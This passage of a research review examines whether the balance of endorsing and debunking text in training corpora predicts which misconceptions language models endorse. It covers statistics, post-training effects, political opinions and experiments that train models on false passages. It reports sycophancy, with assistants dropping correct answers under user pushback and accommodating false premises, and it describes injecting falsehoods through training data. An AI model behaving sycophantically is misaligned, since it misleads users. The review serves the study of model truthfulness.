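Free-text answers are closest to how people use chatbots, and a single answer can both correct a misconception and act on it. For example, a woman with diabetes might ask how to remove a splinter from her red, injured toe when she needs to see a doctor. A model may warn her not to try it and then give her step-by-step instructions.

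*MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) used two scores to capture such answers. It collected 1,103 questions from a Reddit medical forum to which a clinician had responded by correcting the patient's assumption instead of answering as asked. One score recorded whether the model addressed the false assumption, and the other whether its answer still accommodated it. GPT-5 addressed the assumptions 88% of the time but accommodated them 73% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 78% and 60%. Both scores are needed because the first alone would make the models look fairly safe and the second alone would make them look easily misled.

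GPT-5 did the scoring, and its judgements matched those of physicians in 93% of a sample. Many of the assumptions concerned the patient's own case, such as a faulty heart-rate reading from a ring, so these rates do not measure belief in popular misconceptions. Researchers studying misconceptions could still use both scores, but they would need to decide in advance whether an answer that corrects a myth and then relies on it counts as endorsement.

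### Log-probability differences

Researchers can avoid interpreting an answer by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to a false and a true completion of the same text. If *c* is the context, *f* the false completion and *t* the true one, the difference is

Δ = log P(*f* | *c*) − log P(*t* | *c*).

A positive Δ means the model assigns the falsehood the higher probability. The log-probability of a completion of several tokens is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it.

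Suppose that after "Bats are", a model gives "blind" a probability of 0.02. It gives "able" 0.03, then "to" 0.98, then "see" 0.1, so the probability of "able to see" is 0.03 × 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.0029. With natural logarithms, Δ = −3.9 − (−5.8) = 1.9, so the false ending is about seven times as likely as the true one under the model.

This result partly reflects length, because every extra token lowers the probability of a completion. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens gives −3.9 for the false ending and −1.9 for the true one, so the model now appears to prefer the truth. Neither the total nor the per-token score is always the right one to use. The two endings together also have only about 2% of the probability, and Δ doesn't measure the other 98%, which could include "nearly blind" or "not blind".

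TruthfulQA's multiple-choice scores use the same probabilities. As *No One Size Fits All* (2026) explains, MC1 counts a question as correct if the true answer has the highest log-probability of the options. MC2 is the total probability of the true answers divided by the total for all the listed answers. MC2 is more useful for relating endorsement to corpus counts because it distinguishes a narrow preference for a myth from an overwhelming one, while MC1 treats both as the same error.

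The style of the completions also affects the comparison, as with the negations that Namjoo and colleagues found in TruthfulQA's true answers. Stating each myth and comparing the probabilities of the same two words, "True" and "False", can reduce this problem. A general bias toward "False" would not change the ranking of the myths if it lowered Δ equally for all of them.

Merely mentioning an answer can also make a model favour it. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, added single sentences to multiple-choice questions and measured how much each shifted the log-probability difference between two options. On a general-knowledge test, the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which does not indicate which option is correct, moved models towards B by 50–100% as much as a professor's statement that the answer was B.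 A prompt that states a misconception may therefore raise the probability of the misconception's wording, whether or not the model endorses the claim.

Probabilities predict short answers well. In the same study, the option letter with the highest probability matched the letter the model wrote at least 98.5% of the time, except for two base models that sometimes wrote no letter. A longer answer could still differ from the most probable option, and none of these measures shows whether a model would rely on the misconception in a later decision.

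### What post-training changes

A base model should give "blind" a high probability after "My grandmother always told me that bats are", but an assistant built from it may deny that bats are blind. If researchers compare corpus counts only with the assistant's answers, post-training could hide a relation between those counts and the base model's predictions.

Yao and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions on TruthfulQA and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They used 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct are assistants built from the same base model.

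| Assistant | TruthfulQA, base | TruthfulQA, assistant | MMLU, base | MMLU, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 38% | 45% | 56% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 41% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Tülu 3 | 41% | 48% | 64% | 64% |
| Mistral | 39% | 54% | 58% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 | 62% | 68% | 71% | 71% |

Post-training improved accuracy on misconceptions by 6 to 17 percentage points but barely changed general knowledge. Llama 3.1 Instruct ended up 10 points ahead of Tülu 3. The two share a base model, so their pretraining text can't explain the gap. In OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, for which the researchers had the intermediate versions, all of the gain appeared after the first stage, which trains the model on example answers.

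The base models received prompts in plain text and the assistants received them in a chat format, so the format may account for part of the improvement. The figures are also averages over the whole test, so they do not show whether post-training lowers endorsement of every myth by a similar amount, which would leave the ranking unchanged, or corrects only some myths. OLMo 2 is a good model for testing this, because its training data are searchable and it still answers more than half of the questions incorrectly after post-training.

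Post-training seems to change how a model responds more than what it has learned. Researchers can find a direction in a model's internal activity that separates true statements from false ones. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that shifting the activity of the Llama 3.1 assistant along the direction found in its base model could reverse its true/false judgements about as well as using the direction found in the assistant itself. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that post-training barely changed the components that retrieve answers, but the ten strongest components that carry a user's stated opinion had more than twice the effect they had in the base model.

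This may explain why post-training can make a model more truthful when a user asks a neutral question and more compliant when the user is wrong. *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of four open models and cites instruction tuning as the reason for their high susceptibility to users' false claims. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, the base models that could hold a conversation mostly kept a correct answer when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every assistant gave up its answer more often than its base model. When the user suggested a specific wrong answer instead, the assistants switched to it in 61% to 100% of cases.

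Post-training also makes models more confident. It made the log-probability gap between a model's top two options 2 to 20 times as large. A base model might assign a probability of 30% to a myth and 70% to its correction, while the assistant assigns 1% and 99%. Both would choose the correction, but the base model's probabilities can vary more from myth to myth.

The fairest way to test whether a misconception's frequency in the corpus predicts endorsement is to test the base model and the assistant on the same misconceptions, with the same wording as far as possible. If frequency correlates with endorsement in the base model but not in the assistant, that would suggest that post-training overrode the effect of the corpus. If neither model shows a correlation, post-training does not explain its absence.

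### When models endorse almost nothing

Assistants now reject most familiar misconceptions when users ask about them directly, as in the tests on psychological and vaccine myths, but they still have more trouble with false premises. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model rejected 80.0% of false premises, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Not every false premise is a popular misconception, so the remaining 20% doesn't measure how often the model believes myths. These figures are from April 2026, and newer models may do better.

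When a model endorses few misconceptions, users benefit, but researchers have little variation to explain. If the model rejects all twelve myths in a study, every myth has the same score, and the Spearman correlation between endorsement and support share is undefined. The study then can't show whether support share affects endorsement, even if the shares range from 1% to 90%.

A single endorsed myth provides little evidence about whether support share predicts endorsement. Even if the model endorses only the myth with the highest support share of the twelve, which is the best possible result for that predictor, the correlation is only 0.48 because the other eleven myths are tied on endorsement. If support share had no effect, the endorsed myth would still have the highest share one time in twelve.

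A longer list of myths does not raise this ceiling by itself. In general, if a model endorses *k* of *n* myths and they are the *k* with the highest support shares, the correlation is

ρ<sub>max</sub> = √(3*k*(*n* − *k*) / (*n*² − 1)).

If a model endorses 4 of 50 myths, the highest possible correlation between how often a myth appears in the corpus and whether the model endorses it is 0.47. If it endorses 25, the maximum is 0.87. A low correlation for a current assistant may therefore occur because it endorses few myths, rather than because the corpus is irrelevant.

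Asking each question many times gives a rate of endorsement instead of a single yes or no, but it can easily miss rare endorsements. A model that endorses a myth 2% of the time has about a two in three chance of rejecting it in all of 20 independent attempts. Log-probability differences avoid this problem because they vary between myths even when the model always answers correctly. For example, a model might give one myth a probability of 0.1% and another 0.001%. If corpus counts predicted this difference, that would be evidence about how models learn, but few users would ever see the difference in the model's answers.

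## Whether corpus counts predict endorsement

*Diagnosing our datasets* comes closest to directly testing whether training text predicts which misconceptions a model endorses, but it covers only twelve medical claims. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal estimated how many documents endorse each claim and compared this with several models' answers about it. The models' endorsement of a claim followed the share of documents discussing it that endorse it more closely than the number of endorsing documents. That fits the hypothesis about balance, but with so few claims the difference could easily be due to chance.

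### The twelve claims

The table shows the estimates for Dolma. The paper gives the endorsing shares and counts, and the debunking counts are calculated from these. For example, a share of 31% means 69 debunking documents for every 31 endorsing ones. Chelation therapy removes metals from the body, Gerson therapy is a special diet, and MMS is a bleach solution sold as a remedy.

| Claim | Support share | Endorsing documents | Debunking documents |
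|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy treats arthritis | 66% | 330 | 170 |
| Fluoride causes cancer | 61% | 5,000 | 3,200 |
| Gerson therapy treats cancer | 52% | 7,200 | 6,600 |
| Antiperspirants cause breast cancer | 43% | 1,800 | 2,400 |
| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 46,000 | 100,000 |
| Ivermectin treats COVID | 30% | 27,000 | 63,000 |
| Masks reduce oxygenation | 29% | 390 | 950 |
| Chelation treats autism | 23% | 990 | 3,300 |
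| Chelation treats cancer | 20% | 780 | 3,100 |
| 5G causes COVID | 13% | 7,000 | 47,000 |
| MMS treats autism | 6% | 120 | 1,900 |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% | 330 | 7,900 |

The claim about vaccines and autism has by far the most endorsing documents, about 46,000, but more than twice as many documents reject it. The magnet therapy claim has only about 330 endorsing documents, but the highest share of endorsements, because hardly any documents refute it. Models should endorse the vaccine claim more readily if they learn from the number of endorsements, and the magnet claim more readily if they learn from the balance between endorsements and rejections.

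The shares are fairly consistent between the two larger corpora, Dolma and RedPajama, with a Spearman correlation of 0.88 based on the published figures. C4 is much smaller, so its estimates are less reliable. For example, its share for MMS and autism is 58%, compared with 6% in Dolma, but the C4 figure is based on about eight endorsing documents.

Jia and colleagues asked four general-purpose assistants with 7 to 11 billion parameters (Alpaca, Flan-T5, OLMo Instruct and Llama 3.1 Instruct) two questions about each claim. The direct question was "Is there any evidence that X causes Y?" and the presupposing question was "How does X cause Y?"

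| Question | Denied the claim | Supported it | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 85% | 10% | 4% |
| Presupposing | 54% | 31% | 13% |

These percentages are consistent with one answer per model for each claim, in which case 10% would be about 5 of 48 answers and 31% about 15 of 48. All the models denied that vaccines contain microchips when asked directly, but Alpaca and Flan-T5 gave technical-sounding explanations when asked how vaccines contain them. Models with extra medical training did no better overall, supporting the claims in 17% of answers to direct questions and 27% of answers to questions that presupposed them.

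### Support share and raw count

To compare the answers with the corpora, the researchers gave each denial 0 points, each neutral answer 1 and each supportive answer 2. They added the points from the two questions to give each model a score from 0 to 4 on each claim. This score had a Spearman correlation of 0.28 with the support share and −0.20 with the number of endorsing documents.

They also split the claims into a lower and an upper half, first by share and then by count, and compared the average scores.

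| Model | Claims ranked by | Lower six | Upper six |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | support share | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| OLMo | endorsing documents | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Alpaca | support share | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Alpaca | endorsing documents | 1.33 | 0.67 |

The share predicts endorsement better for both models, but the averages rest on few points. With six claims in each half, OLMo's averages of 0.33 and 0.67 are totals of 2 and 4 points. Changing one denial in the lower half to a supportive answer would have made the halves equal. Alpaca's totals were 3 and 9, so it would have taken three such changes.

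One author labelled all the answers. Many were probably easy to label, but some were ambiguous. When asked how chelation treats cancer, for example, Alpaca and Llama 3.1 gave answers that hinted it might work and then mentioned the lack of evidence. Another reader could label such an answer neutral, supportive or a denial, and changing a single label can remove the whole difference for OLMo. The scores would be more trustworthy if a second annotator who did not know the support shares had also labelled the answers.

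The best evidence that the share matters comes from the claims about fluoride and magnet therapy, which have the highest shares in Dolma. None of the three models with searchable corpora (OLMo, Alpaca and Flan-T5) denied either claim. If the share had no effect, and these were the only two of the twelve claims that none of the models denied, the chance that they would also have the two highest shares would be 1 in 66. But the researchers did not set out to test this, and the models' corpora overlap, so the models are not independent.

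The result may also depend almost entirely on the fluoride and magnet claims. If OLMo denied neither claim on either question, it scored at least 2 on each claim, which accounts for all 4 of its points in the upper half. It must then have denied the other four claims in that half both times, including the one about vaccines and autism. Without the fluoride and magnet claims, OLMo would have endorsed the low-share claims slightly more than the high-share ones.

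### The comparison with medical jargon

The same paper has a much firmer result about clinical abbreviations. Jia and colleagues used 147 pairs of an abbreviation and its meaning, such as "CVA" and "costovertebral angle", and asked models to expand the abbreviation in a snippet from a clinical note. They estimated how many documents in each corpus used the abbreviation with that meaning. The Spearman correlation between this estimate and accuracy ranged from 0.56 to 0.72 across models and corpora. For OLMo and Dolma it was 0.72, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.63 to 0.79.

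The method included removing irrelevant matches, such as pages where "CA" means California instead of cancer. Without this step, the correlations fell to between 0.44 and 0.66.

The abbreviations also suggest that models learn how common a term is on the web, which can differ from how common it is in practice. A second test included "AVSS", short for "afebrile, vital signs stable", which appears more than 10,000 times in one set of hospital discharge notes but in only about 12 documents in Dolma. Every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet got it wrong.

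However, Flan-T5's accuracy correlated about equally with counts in C4, its pretraining corpus (0.64), and counts in Dolma, which it was not trained on (0.65). As with trivia, the counts in different corpora were very similar, so it is hard to show that the training text itself, rather than something else about common terms, explains the accuracy.

Accuracy at a given corpus count also varies with model size. About 840 documents in RedPajama use "AMA" for "advanced maternal age". LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters never got this meaning right, while the 33-billion and 65-billion versions got it right 77% and 94% of the time.

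The relation is probably stronger for jargon because, as with Dante's birthplace, hardly any text contradicts the right answer. Most mentions of the disputed claims, by contrast, are refutations. The jargon study also had twelve times as many items, so its estimate is much more precise.

### Statistical power

A researcher can estimate the precision of a correlation *r* by converting it to *z* = atanh(*r*), which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* items, or 1/3 for twelve claims. Converted back to *r*, the 95% interval around 0.28 runs from about −0.35 to 0.74, which includes both a moderate negative relation and one as strong as the relation for jargon. The interval around −0.20 runs from about −0.69 to 0.42.

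Overlapping intervals don't settle whether the share predicts endorsement better than the count, because both correlations come from the same twelve scores. Williams's test is designed for this situation. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, used it to compare how closely models' political opinions follow their training text and public opinion. If 1 stands for endorsement, 2 for the share and 3 for the count, the test statistic is

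*t* = (*r*<sub>12</sub> − *r*<sub>13</sub>) √[(*n* − 1)(1 + *r*<sub>23</sub>)] / √[2*K*(*n* − 1)/(*n* − 3) + (*r*<sub>12</sub> + *r*<sub>13</sub>)²(1 − *r*<sub>23</sub>)³/4],

with *n* − 3 degrees of freedom and

*K* = 1 − *r*<sub>12</sub>² − *r*<sub>13</sub>² − *r*<sub>23</sub>² + 2*r*<sub>12</sub>*r*<sub>13</sub>*r*<sub>23</sub>.

In Dolma, the share and the count correlate at 0.37. Putting 0.28, −0.20 and 0.37 into the formula gives *t* = 1.42 with 9 degrees of freedom, or a *p*-value of about 0.19. This is only approximate because the test assumes Pearson correlations and these are rank correlations. If the share and the count predicted endorsement equally well, a gap at least this large would appear in about one study in five. The study therefore doesn't establish that the share is the better predictor.

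It also had little chance of doing so. If the true correlation between share and endorsement is 0.28, a study of twelve claims has about a 14% chance of finding a statistically significant relation. To raise this to 80%, researchers would need

*n* = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) / atanh(0.28))² ≈ 98,

or about 100 claims. A true correlation of 0.5 would need about 30. Showing that the share beats the count would take roughly 40 claims, if the true correlations are the ones that Jia and colleagues found.

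Those figures also hold only if the model does not deny nearly every claim. If it did, most of the scores would be tied. Jia and colleagues call for a larger study, but nobody appears to have published counts of endorsing and debunking text for a longer list of misconceptions.

### The three hypotheses as a regression

A larger study could test the hypotheses about frequency together instead of comparing two separate correlations. Let *p* be the probability that a model endorses a myth, and let *E* and *D* be the numbers of endorsing and debunking mentions in its corpus. A simple regression is

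log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α + β<sub>E</sub> log *E* + β<sub>D</sub> log *D* + error.

The left side is the log-odds of endorsement. Because the right side uses logarithms of the counts, going from 10 mentions to 100 has the same effect as going from 1,000 to 10,000. If some counts are zero, researchers can add 1 to every count before taking logarithms. Each hypothesis predicts a pattern in the two coefficients.

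| Hypothesis | β<sub>E</sub> | β<sub>D</sub> | Effect of doubling *E* and *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every mention counts | positive | positive | endorsement rises |
| Only endorsing mentions count | positive | zero | endorsement rises |
| The balance counts | positive | equal to −β<sub>E</sub> | no change |

Doubling both counts adds (β<sub>E</sub> + β<sub>D</sub>) log 2 to the log-odds. If β<sub>D</sub> = −β<sub>E</sub>, this is zero and only the ratio of the counts matters. The two terms then combine into β<sub>E</sub> log(*E*/*D*), and because *E*/*D* equals *s*/(1 − *s*), where *s* is the support share, the regression needs only *s* from the counts. If β<sub>D</sub> is negative but smaller in size than β<sub>E</sub>, debunking lowers the log-odds, but they still rise when endorsements and refutations grow by the same factor.

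The value of β<sub>D</sub> can change whether the vaccine claim or the magnet claim has the higher predicted odds of endorsement. Dolma has about 140 times as many documents endorsing the vaccine claim as the magnet claim, and about 600 times as many debunking it. If β<sub>E</sub> = 1 and β<sub>D</sub> = −1, the odds are about 4 times as high for the magnet claim. If β<sub>D</sub> is −0.5 instead, they are nearly 6 times as high for the vaccine claim. The odds are equal when β<sub>D</sub> is about −0.77, so the magnet claim has the higher odds only if refutations are more than about 77% as powerful as endorsements on this logarithmic scale.

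The regression also shows why the correlation of −0.20 is not evidence that endorsing text has no effect. Under all three hypotheses, β<sub>E</sub> is positive, but β<sub>E</sub> is the effect of more endorsements when the amount of debunking stays the same, and famous myths tend to have a lot of both. Even if the support share completely determined how the twelve claims ranked on endorsement, the endorsing count would correlate with that ranking at only 0.37, its correlation with the share.

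This overlap makes the coefficients hard to estimate. For the twelve claims in Dolma, log *E* and log *D* have a Pearson correlation of about 0.80. This makes the variance of each estimated coefficient 1/(1 − 0.80²), or about 2.8, times what it would be if the counts were uncorrelated, so a study would need nearly three times as many myths for the same precision. Researchers could reduce the correlation by choosing myths that break the pattern, such as obscure claims that nobody has refuted and famous claims that hardly anyone endorses.

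The twelve claims contain one such pair. Magnet therapy and vaccine microchips each have about 330 endorsing documents in Dolma, but magnet therapy has about 170 debunking ones and microchips about 7,900. When asked directly, OLMo denied the microchip claim but did not deny the magnet claim, as the hypothesis about balance predicts. It should endorse the two equally if only endorsements mattered, and the microchip claim more if every mention mattered. This is weak evidence, though, because it is only one pair and the two claims differ in other ways. A microchip in a vaccine is far-fetched, while many shops sell magnetic bracelets for sore joints.

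### Other explanations for a correlation

That difference in plausibility is a confounder because it could affect both the support share and the model's answers, and so produce a correlation between them. A claim that sounds reasonable attracts fewer refutations. A model may also be more likely to endorse it because it fits with other things the model has learned, such as that many people use physical therapies for pain. If plausibility correlated at 0.53 with both the support share and endorsement, those two would correlate with each other at 0.28 (0.53 × 0.53) even if the share had no effect on endorsement.

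Counts alone do not explain which answer a model prefers in a controlled setting either. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes models trained on problems that each appeared once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. A model that matched these frequencies would give the right answer 50% of the two answers' combined probability. A model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%, while smaller models did no better than 50%.

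Fame is another possible confounder. Developers may include familiar examples of misinformation, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism, in post-training or check for them before release. The most-mentioned claims would then be the least endorsed, for a reason unrelated to pretraining. According to Jia and colleagues, the developers of OLMo and Flan-T5 used no specifically medical data in instruction tuning. That makes this explanation less likely for those two models, though general examples of good answers can include health questions.

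Scientists have disagreed about some of the twelve claims. Early in the pandemic, some small studies seemed to support ivermectin for COVID, but larger trials later found little or no benefit. An accurate answer to "Is there any evidence?" might mention the early studies and be scored as neutral, which earns half the points of an endorsement. In the corpus, a 2020 page that reports a promising result counts as endorsing the claim, even though researchers had not yet tested it properly. A disputed claim could therefore have a higher share and a higher score even if the model describes the evidence accurately.

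The support share counts all endorsements equally, but their sources may also matter. In Dolma, the documents endorsing the twelve claims came mostly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and rarely from peer-reviewed research. If models learn to rely less on text that resembles advertising, 100 endorsements on shopping sites may have less effect than 10 in newspapers.

Picking up on such differences can help a model predict text, because true and false statements are not spread evenly over documents. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) examined news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if false events were scattered randomly. The overall rate was only about 2%, and the labels reflect whether the article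 presents an event as real, so the finding is mostly about denials. It suggests that a page that denies one thing is more likely to deny another, as a list of debunked myths does. A model could learn to recognize such pages without applying their corrections in other contexts.

A study of 100 claims could add several of these confounders to the regression. Researchers could ask people how plausible each claim sounds, count news stories about it to measure its fame, and record what kinds of sites endorse it. Each added variable would leave fewer degrees of freedom, and some would correlate strongly with the corpus counts.

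Human belief is the hardest confounder to handle because it partly causes the text. People who believe that vaccines cause autism write posts saying so, and those posts persuade others. Belief can also reach the model through post-training, if the people who rate answers share the misconception. A survey might predict endorsement better than a corpus count even if the model learned the misconception entirely from its corpus, because the survey measures belief well and the count has many errors.

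### False memories and human belief

There is some evidence that models' probabilities follow what people believe. In *Confidence Cartography* (2026), Sanchez studied the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory. It is named after the false memory that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s. Other examples are the *Star Wars* misquotation "Luke, I am your father" and the spelling "Berenstein Bears" for the Berenstain Bears children's books.

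Sanchez gave each text to seven Pythia base models and recorded the probability of every token given the tokens before it. The ratio of a model's confidence in the false version to its confidence in the true one shows how strongly the model favours the false memory. Across 13 items, the Spearman correlation between this ratio and the share of people with the false memory was 0.72 for the model with 1 billion parameters and 0.65 for those with 410 million and 6.9 billion.

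The human figures come at least partly from a poll. For *Mandela Effect* (2022), YouGov asked 1,000 American adults about nine such examples, and 13% said that Mandela had died in prison. False memories were more common than accurate ones for seven of the examples. The software released with *Confidence Cartography* also refers to nine items, but the published *p*-value of 0.016 fits 13 items, so the other four figures presumably come from somewhere else.

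A correlation of 0.72 across 13 items has a 95% interval of about 0.28 to 0.91, so a relation probably exists, though its strength is uncertain. Sanchez interprets the correlation as evidence that confidence follows how readily beliefs spread through training corpora, but the study did not count anything in a corpus. People and models may both misspell "Berenstain" because many other names end in "-stein".

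This would be a good subject for a corpus count because the Pythia models' training corpus, the Pile, is searchable, and a misspelling or misquotation is a fixed string. An exact search would find nearly every case, though researchers would need to separate ordinary uses from articles about the Mandela effect, which print both versions. If the ratio of wrong to right versions in the Pile predicted the model's confidence better than the poll did, that would support the idea that the model learned the error from its corpus. The results might not apply to medical claims, which people state in many ways and argue about. In the medical part of the same study, comparing Pythia-6.9B's confidence in the two versions identified the true statement in 88% of pairs.

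van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025), in *On Fact and Frequency*, looked at frequency without using a corpus or a survey. They took up to 181 false statements about climate change that a model had correctly judged to be false, and rewrote them to sound uncertain, for example with "may" or "it is believed that". Three models stopped calling about a quarter of the rewritten statements false. The researchers also asked each model how frequently people make statements of that type, on a scale from 1 to 100.

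Statements that a model rated as more frequent were less likely to be called false. A 10-point increase in the rating multiplied the odds of a judgement other than "false" by about 2.0 for GPT-4o, 1.6 for DeepSeek-v2 and 1.3 for Llama 3. The ratings explained little of the variation in judgements. The pseudo-R², a rough measure of how much they explained, was 0.20 for GPT-4o and below 0.04 for the other two.

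A model's estimate of how often people say something is not a count of how often it appears in the model's corpus. The model might even base its estimate on how true the statement sounds, which would reverse the supposed direction of cause. Rewriting the statements may also have affected both measures. "It is believed that the climate is not changing" is arguably true, since some people believe it, and the wording suggests that the claim is common. About half the time, statements with such phrases were no longer called false. Van de Sande and colleagues describe the study as exploratory, and it adds little evidence that corpus frequency affects endorsement.

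### Political opinions

Studies of politics have come closer to counting both sides in a corpus and comparing the result with a model's answers. Xu and colleagues used 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as the death penalty, abortion and religious gatherings during the pandemic. They searched five corpora with keywords for each case, then had Llama 3 70B rate how strongly each document supported the court's decision, from 1 to 5. The average rating resembles the share of documents that support the decision.

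They then asked eight models for their view of each case 30 times, using six versions of the prompt. The Pearson correlation between Dolma's average stance and the model's answers was 0.63 for OLMo-Instruct and 0.57 for an OLMo model with only the first stage of post-training. With 32 cases, the 95% interval around 0.63 is about 0.36 to 0.80.

The study also tested human belief as a rival explanation. An earlier survey had asked at least 1,500 Americans about each case. Both OLMo models correlated significantly more strongly with Dolma than with the public, Democrats or Republicans (Williams's test). Llama 3 70B's correlation with RedPajama (0.53) was not significantly different from its correlation with Democrats (0.48). Studies of misconceptions lack this kind of comparison.

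But GPT-4o, whose corpus is secret, also agreed with Dolma significantly more than with the public. Dolma may represent the web in general, or both models may have learned similar views in post-training. The stance ratings are also a weakness, since they correlated at only 0.68 with human ratings in a sample of 80 documents.

Ceron and colleagues found an even stronger relation across eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. They measured the balance of support and opposition in samples from each corpus and compared it with the models' responses to 239 policy statements, each presented 2,160 times in various forms.

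| Model | Corpus | Pearson correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, after training on example answers | example answers | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2, base | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia, base | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The relation already appears in most of the base models, so post-training cannot be its only cause. The intervals are wide because there are only eight issues, and Ceron and colleagues attribute Pythia's result to its many invalid answers. The corpora's stances also correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, so a model's opinions would probably match another model's corpus almost as well as its own, as Flan-T5's accuracy on jargon did. The researchers say their results do not show that changing the data would change the model proportionally.

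These results make it more plausible that balance also matters for misconceptions, but neither study reports whether the number of supporting documents would predict the models' opinions as well as the average stance does. Political questions also differ from factual ones because they often have no agreed correct answer. Learning a lot of physiology can lead a model to reject a medical myth even when forums repeat it, but facts alone don't determine whether childcare should be free. A model's opinions may therefore follow its training text more closely than its factual answers do.

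### Counts of causes, diseases and state media

*On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2024) searched Dolma and ROOTS, the corpus for the BLOOM models, for correct statements of cause and effect and for the same statements reversed, as in "lung cancer causes smoking". Correct statements were about 12 times as common. The study then compared the models' confidence in the correct statement with the relative frequency of the reversed one. The same design would suit misconceptions, but the result cannot show whether debunking works, because a reversed statement competes with the correct one without explicitly denying it.

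*Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) compared how often diseases appear alongside demographic groups in the Pile, how models represent the prevalence of those diseases, and their actual prevalence in the United States. The models' representations matched actual prevalence poorly. The real figures are useful because a model could match its corpus simply because both are correct. Misconceptions are all false, so truth cannot explain why a model endorses some more than others. However, co-occurrence counts like these do not record whether a text supports or rejects a claim.

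Research on state media counts text by who published it. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus, with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared enough five-word sequences to count as a match. For documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate reached 24%. The corpus-wide average therefore greatly understates how much of the text on these subjects matches state articles, just as medical misinformation can be rare overall but common in text about a particular claim.

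The proportions also differ between languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of the Uyghur web text in a large open collection. Researchers can use such differences by comparing one model's answers in different languages. Waight and colleagues asked commercial models, in both Chinese and English, about Chinese leaders and institutions, and human annotators judged the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models gave answers more favourable to the government in the languages of countries with less media freedom.

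Researchers could make a similar comparison for misconceptions by asking one model, in both Spanish and English, about a myth that is widely endorsed in Spanish text but mostly refuted in English text. The support share would differ between the languages, while the myth's plausibility and much of the post-training would stay roughly the same. However, the myth's fame and how many people believe it would also differ between Spanish and English speakers, and what a model learns in one language can affect its answers in another. Waight and colleagues therefore supplemented their audits by training a model on additional state media to see whether its answers changed.

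## Training experiments that vary false text

A misconception's support share could correlate with endorsement even if the share had no effect, because the misconception's plausibility or fame could influence both. Researchers can rule out such explanations by varying the training text across copies of one model and comparing the copies' answers, much as Kandpal and colleagues did when they deleted documents about trivia. The claim is the same for every copy, so its plausibility can't explain a difference between them.

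Most of these experiments use continued pretraining, which is further next-token training of an existing model on new text. It takes far less compute than training a model from scratch, but the false text comes after the model has learned the truth from its original corpus.

### Changing the false share

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) further trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 52 facts. Each fact had a true answer and a plausible false one, such as "cheetah" and "tiger" for the fastest animal. They put both answers into passages written like encyclopedia entries, news stories, forum posts, social media captions and academic papers, then varied the share of passages that gave the false answer.

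| False share of the passages | False answers after training |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | 55–64% |

(The paper's abstract says that shares of 50% to 100% flip over 55% of answers, but the detailed results show this only from 90% upwards.)

Another 25–35% of answers typically matched neither option. If that figure was 30% throughout, false answers made up about 10% of the remaining answers when 10% of the passages were false, 43% when half were false, and 79–91% at the highest shares of false passages. The answers therefore roughly followed the mix of passages, like those of the best predictor in the smashed-mirror example.

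The models kept their preferences for long stretches of training and then switched abruptly. When all the passages were false, the shift became visible after about 1,000 training steps. At four passages per step, the models had seen about 77 false passages per fact by then. Some of the abruptness may come from the scoring, which counts a fact as flipped when the false answer becomes more probable than the true one, even if the two probabilities have been converging gradually.

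The models' original pretraining text must have mentioned ice hockey pucks far more than 77 times. The support share for "ball" over their whole training would have been close to zero, yet the recent passages changed their answers. A count that treats all training text alike would not capture this effect. Text from the final stage of training may have more influence than the same amount of text from the beginning, although ordinary pretraining mixes myths and corrections throughout.

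The corpus also contained only passages about the tested facts, so a false share of 10% meant that a tenth of all the training text in this stage was false. Training on such a narrow corpus also sharply lowered the models' scores on a test of common sense, much more than the same kind of training without false answers did. When asked to justify a false answer, models at an early stage gave coherent explanations, such as that helium has four protons. Later models kept the false answer but often justified it with repetitive fragments.

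The damage did not extend to popular misconceptions in general. Scores on TruthfulQA and a test of alignment with human preferences showed no significant change in six of eight comparisons. A model can apparently learn a false claim, such as that hockey players hit a ball, without becoming more likely to repeat a common misconception, such as that a smashed mirror brings bad luck.

When Churina and colleagues asked the questions in Russian, the models trained on English falsehoods also gave fewer correct answers, but more often gave unclear answers instead of the false one. Comparing one model's endorsement of a myth in English and Spanish might therefore understate the effect of the support share.

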